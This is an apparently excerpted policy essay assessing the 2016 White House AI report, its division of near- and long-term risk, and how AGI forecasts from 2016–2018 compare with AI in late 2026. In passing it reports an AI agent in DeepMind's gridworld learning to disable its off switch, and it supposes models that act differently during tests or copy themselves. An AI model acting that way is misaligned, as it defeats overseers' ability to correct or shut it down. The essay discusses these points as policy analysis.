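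MIRI's Soares also advised against "broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and the technology could do a great deal of good in the meantime. In the long term he wanted governments to encourage developers to cooperate across companies and countries, so that they would not race each other. The council gave MIRI much of what it had asked for: support for long-term research, interest in milestones and no broad regulation. It also cited a MIRI paper on the history of failed AI predictions. MIRI called the council's recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

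In 2016, the council could fairly say that worried and unworried experts wanted similar policies, which is some evidence for its argument. But MIRI was advising on what would be useful at the time, and its satisfaction does not show that research alone would be enough.

### Which measures depend on the answer

| Measure | If the fears are unfounded | If they are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and testing | Prevents accidents in cars, hospitals and weapons | Must also work on a system that behaves differently during tests |
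| Security | Protects private data and trade secrets | Must also keep a dangerous model from being stolen or copying itself |
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn from ordinary failures | Early warning of loss of control |
| Expertise in government | Better rules and purchases | Officials can check developers' claims about danger |
| Compute thresholds | Mostly paperwork | Show officials which models to examine |
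| Tests for loss of control | Little use | Can find dangerous behaviour before release |
| Power to halt a model | Occasional use against a faulty product | Might prevent a disaster |
| International limits | Delay useful AI | Reduce the pressure to race |

Verification, security, incident reporting and government expertise fit the council's argument, because a government would want them whether or not the fears were justified. The details and budgets would differ, however. Ordinary commercial security may be adequate for a model whose theft would only cost its owner money, but not for one that a thief could use to do great harm. An incident form designed for car crashes has no place to record that a model tried to copy itself.

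The other four measures are worth adopting mainly if the fears are justified. A compute threshold is a partial exception, because officials can also use it to find models that might help someone make a biological weapon, which is a danger even if people never lose control of AI.

The argument is weakest for policies that help in one case and do harm in the other. Booz Allen wanted AI to be open source "by default", and Engine, a group representing startups, thought openness might protect against some future threats. If AI stays narrow, open code spreads the benefits and lets outsiders find flaws. But if a developer publishes a model that people cannot control, nobody can recall the copies. The government's 2016 research plan encouraged research towards general AI, and public funding for that research raises a similar problem.

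### What could the government have prepared in 2016?

It would have been premature to adopt most of the measures that depend on the fears, but the government could have started preparing them.

The easiest preparation would have been a public record of how much computing power developers used to train their largest models. A few analysts could have compiled it, because companies still published most of their research. Choosing a threshold would have been harder. Suppose officials had set it at 10^23 operations, a hundred times JASON's estimate for training a neural network. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, would have been one of the first systems to cross it, and a false alarm. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold would also have caught an important model more than two years before ChatGPT.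 Officials would have needed the authority to keep adjusting the threshold.

Small-scale tests for loss of control were possible by 2017. In November of that year, DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of very simple computer games for testing learning programs. In one game, a program can collect more reward if it first presses a button that disables its off switch. DeepMind tried two programs, and one learned to press the button. A small team made these games, so the government could have commissioned something similar very cheaply. Officials would have learned little from the results about the systems of the 2020s, but they would have had people who knew how to design such tests.

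American regulators could already ground aircraft and order recalls of dangerous cars, so a legal power to halt a model had precedents. But nobody in 2016 could have specified what evidence should trigger it, and a vague power might have deterred investment or invited political misuse. Studying which agency should hold the power, and what it would have to prove, would have avoided most of those risks.

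International limits would have been the hardest to prepare, because a treaty would have had to define systems that did not exist, and nobody knew how to check compliance. Such agreements also take a long time. American scientists spent years working out the case against missile defences and discussing it with Soviet colleagues before the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. The State Department could at least have added loss of control to its list of AI issues.

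As a rough guess, all these preparations would have cost a few million dollars a year, a tiny part of federal spending on AI research. The greater demand would have been on officials' time. The council's request for long-term research and monitoring left room for such work, but an official who had read that the fears should have "little impact on current policy" had no strong reason to make time for it.

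### Dividing the near term from the long term

Scholars soon questioned the division between near-term and long-term risk that the council had relied on. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them. Much like the council, he reasoned that the two sides don't need to settle their argument where one activity serves both. His examples were technical safety research, AI experts in government jobs, and a professional norm that AI researchers should care about their effects on society. But Baum claimed only that some activities serve both sides, which is much easier to defend than a claim about nearly all federal policy on AI.

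In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the divide between the two kinds of concern a mistake. They argued that the policies, research directions and collaborations people choose now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. If so, long-term worries are a reason to prefer some present policies to others, which is a problem for the council's position.

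Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the two labels also mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. They cite the White House report as an example because it implicitly equated long-term concerns with general AI. The council left out the very long-lasting effects that existing AI can have, for instance by making inequality harder to reverse, and the possibility that much more advanced AI might arrive soon.

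Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a debate in which the two sides argued different points. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, cited a survey as evidence that experts did not expect superintelligence any time soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start work at that point. The council's first premise, that general AI was decades away, does not settle that question either.

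Corinne Cath and colleagues criticised the council on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2018), which compares the White House report with those of the House of Commons and the European Parliament. They found that all three dealt adequately with many ethical, social and economic topics but lacked an overall political vision and a long-term strategy for the kind of society that governments wanted to build with AI. Luciano Floridi, the sceptic from the EU's expert group, co-wrote the paper, so a person could reject the fears completely and still think that working through present problems was not enough.

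The dispute became angrier in 2023, after AI researchers and executives publicly drew attention to the risk of extinction. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, described the outrage of some AI ethicists and warned that the quarrel could leave neither kind of risk under control. Some campaigners have since taken a middle position. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to making general AI the sole focus, because highly capable models already need urgent governance.

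### The argument without "decades away"

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) defends a similar approach for a new reason. The council relied on general AI being far off. Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

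The three researchers want "a broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment is only one part. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer whether a criminal, a software fault or an uncontrolled AI has disabled them. The council used the same reasoning but did not emphasise resilience.

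Kapoor and colleagues are also trying to provide the warning that the argument depends on. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, an ability that many forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between open-ended research and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly.

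*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay by oliviahelens, argues that AI differs too much from normal technology for this approach, and that governance and technical work on alignment are extremely urgent. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's comment on the newer article, considers the practical objection that organisations that redesign themselves quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely answers that doing nothing is not neutral, because the tools arrive anyway.

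A more serious limit of resilience is that it helps most against harms people can recover from, and a permanent loss of control would not be one of them. Slow institutions may also offer less protection inside an AI company that uses its own models for research, because no clinical trial or cautious customer delays the next step. To guard against loss of control, a government needs tests for it and the power to act on the results, and it has to create both before it knows whether the fears are justified.

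## How well have the reports' forecasts held up?

The White House set aside fears of superintelligence partly because it thought general AI was at least decades away. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, gave the White House's most exact forecast in their covering letter to the National Science and Technology Council's report. In the letter, signed on 12 October 2016, they called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. That period ends in October 2036, so about half of it has passed.

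### Few forecasts had a deadline

| Source | Claim | Can anyone score it now? |
|---|---|---|
| White House letter, 2016 | Human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years | Not before October 2036, unless it arrives sooner |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | General AI at least decades away | The same, if "decades" means two or more |
| JASON, 2017 | No sign of a revolution in general AI; deep learning may affect it only modestly | Yes |
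| European Parliament, 2016 draft | AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades | No, because it says only that this is possible |
| European Parliament, 2017 | The same, "in the long-term" | No, because it has no date |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 | "Little to no progress" towards general AI | It describes 2018 and predicts nothing |
| CESI, 2018 | People might copy the brain within decades; understanding intelligence might take centuries | Not yet |
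| OECD, 2019 | General AI might arrive this century | Not before 2100, unless it arrives sooner |

The House of Commons committee reported only that experts disagreed about when general AI might arrive. The French parliamentary office called a machine takeover improbable, which is a judgement more about danger than timing.

Other people close to the White House report gave vaguer forecasts than the letter did. In the interview MIRI quoted, Obama said "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", and added "if ever". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, told officials that superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

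The European Parliament also made an implicit forecast. It asked for a law to cover developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, but its definition of a smart robot required a physical body and so excluded ChatGPT, which came out less than six years later.

In 1973 James Lighthill doubted that anyone would build general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, and nobody did. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence contrasted his scepticism with claims from the 1960s that researchers would solve machine intelligence "within a generation", but noted that later accounts may have exaggerated how common such claims were.

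### What the White House's own source implied

The council cited a survey that can be compared with the letter. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The council reported that half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040.

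The table gives each group's median years. The last column is a calculation from them and does not appear in the survey.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Estimated chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
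| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

For the whole sample, the chance rises from 10 percent in 2022 to 50 percent in 2040. If it rises evenly, it reaches about 41 percent by 2036, 14 years into that 18-year period (10 + 40 × 14/18). For the most-cited researchers, the same method gives about 28 percent (10 + 40 × 12/26).

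The letter gives no probability for "very unlikely". A 2015 directive for American intelligence agencies defines the phrase as a 5 to 20 percent chance, and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent. Holdren and Smith did not say they were following that scale, but under its definitions the survey supported "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely".

Officials had some reason to give a lower estimate than the survey. They pointed out that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. They also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years ahead. But in the same footnote they cited a study in which technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including one that general AI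 will not arrive within 20 years.

### How far to trust the calculation

The even rise is an assumption. If the chance of a breakthrough is instead the same each year until one happens, the figures become about 43 percent for everyone and 31 percent for the most-cited researchers. Without an assumption about the shape of the curve, the medians show only that the chance by 2036 lies between 10 and 50 percent.

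Each median also comes from a separate question, so the three together may not match any one person's view. Müller and Bostrom left out answers of "never", which 7 people gave for the 50 percent question and 28 for the 90 percent one. Including them would push the dates later. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with a larger survey of AI researchers, which ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. An analyst has to judge how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

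The definitions also differ. The survey's machine only has to do most professions as well as a typical person, while the council's general AI has to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The survey's machine should therefore arrive first, and the chance of the council's version by 2036 should be lower than the table suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

The sample is the biggest weakness. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at conferences on general AI, who probably thought it more achievable than most of their colleagues did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other sceptics had stayed away. The three who answered were not clearly more sceptical, but they are too few to tell.

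Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, thought that only the most-cited group in the early surveys avoided the main sampling problems. If that is right, the group's figure of 28 percent is the better one. It is still above the range that intelligence agencies call "very unlikely", but it is based on answers from 29 people.

### Three signs that general AI might be near

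Researchers told the White House about three kinds of milestone that might show general AI was approaching. The council recommended that officials monitor these milestones, and described them specifically enough to compare with the AI of late 2026.

| Milestone | The council's example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broader, less structured tasks | A robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning | Largely met in software since 2023; no robot known to have met the example |
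| One method replacing many | A single method for work that used to need several | Met by 2022 |
| Transfer learning | From English–Spanish translation to Chinese–French, or to Russian poetry | Met in practice between 2020 and 2023 |

The housecleaning robot is the hardest case. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but said it often made mistakes. That October another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot, and planned for a person to guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. As of early December 2026, no robot is publicly known to match a person at the full range of housecleaning.

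Software has advanced much further. Some of the researchers who spoke to the White House expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one system could handle many loosely defined tasks. GPT-4 came close to that in March 2023, and the GPT-6 models of 2026 can do much longer and less familiar work. "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on one model's designs bound to all five targets. "'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers" (AFP, October 2026) describes how an engineer used another GPT-6 model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. OpenAI didn't build either model specifically for such work.

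Deep learning had begun to replace many other AI methods before the White House published its list. Three months after the list came out, JASON wrote that many researchers believed deep learning had displaced most of AI's traditional approaches. The transformer took this further. Google's researchers designed it for translation, but by the end of 2020 others had used it or closely related designs for writing, recognising images and predicting protein shapes. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single transformer network that could play video games, caption photographs and stack blocks with a robot arm. Specialised tools are still used, however. In OpenAI's protein work, specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

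Google partly met the translation example a month after the council published it. In November 2016 its researchers described a system that could translate between two languages without having trained on examples of that pair. After training on Japanese–English and Korean–English, for instance, it could translate between Japanese and Korean. In 2020 GPT-3 could learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, and by 2023 GPT-4 could write poetry in Russian on request.

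The council had imagined a model that learned to translate and then needed only a little more training to write poems. GPT-4's original training data included large amounts of Russian, so its poems are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. They do show that a developer no longer has to build a separate system for each task, which was the practical obstacle the council described.

By 2023 at the latest, 13 years before the letter's deadline, an official who followed this list would have had good reason to warn the White House that general AI might be approaching. The researchers had said the milestones could show only that it might be.

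### JASON was wrong in both directions

JASON's statement that there were no signs of a revolution in general AI was reasonable in January 2017. Its expectation that deep learning might affect general AI only modestly has held up poorly, because every leading general-purpose model is based on deep learning. JASON did think deep learning might one day answer its question about tipping a street musician. Since 2023, people have been able to show a language model a photograph and ask it that kind of question.

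Many of the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey also misjudged which research approaches would matter most. When asked to choose one or more that might contribute most to human-level machines, 48 percent chose cognitive science, the most popular answer, while 40 percent chose neural networks and 36 percent chose large datasets, the two that today's models combine.

JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars. Its study said that policy was holding them back more than technology, although it also described how old lane markings at roadworks could confuse a car. Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, in part of Phoenix. In November 2026, Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." reported that the company's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. That month California barred them from freeways after several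 had driven into a construction closure.

In the White House letter, Holdren and Smith also predicted that machines would match and exceed people on more and more tasks, and they were right.

### What experts expect now

Some of the people building AI now expect general AI well before 2036. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026). Legg has used the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects general AI within two to three years, according to "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Both men know the technology very well, but they work for a company that benefits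 when people believe general AI is close.

The broader field has been more cautious. In the 2023 round of the survey that Adamczewski analysed, 2,778 researchers collectively gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that these forecasts are sensitive to recent events, and the survey is now three years old. Politicians still use similar dates. In February 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the House of Lords that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, Parliament's official record, 2026).

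Tests on real work give some support to the more cautious forecasts. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

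Epoch's results are good evidence that general AI, as the council defined it, had not arrived by November 2026, because the definition covers the full range of cognitive tasks, including research. Epoch's employees are skilled researchers, so a model could fail this test and still do many jobs as well as a typical person.

### What 2036 could settle

A forecast of "very unlikely" can be sensible even if the event happens, so the outcome will favour one forecaster over another without proving either right. Suppose a sceptic gives general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by October 2036, and someone who trusts the whole survey gives it 40 percent. If it arrives by then, the result favours the survey's supporter by four to one (40 to 10). If it does not, the result favours the sceptic by only three to two (90 to 60).

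People would also have to agree on whether general AI had arrived. If a system meets Legg's definition in 2028 but still does poor research, Legg could say his forecast had come true, and Holdren and Smith could say theirs had not yet failed.
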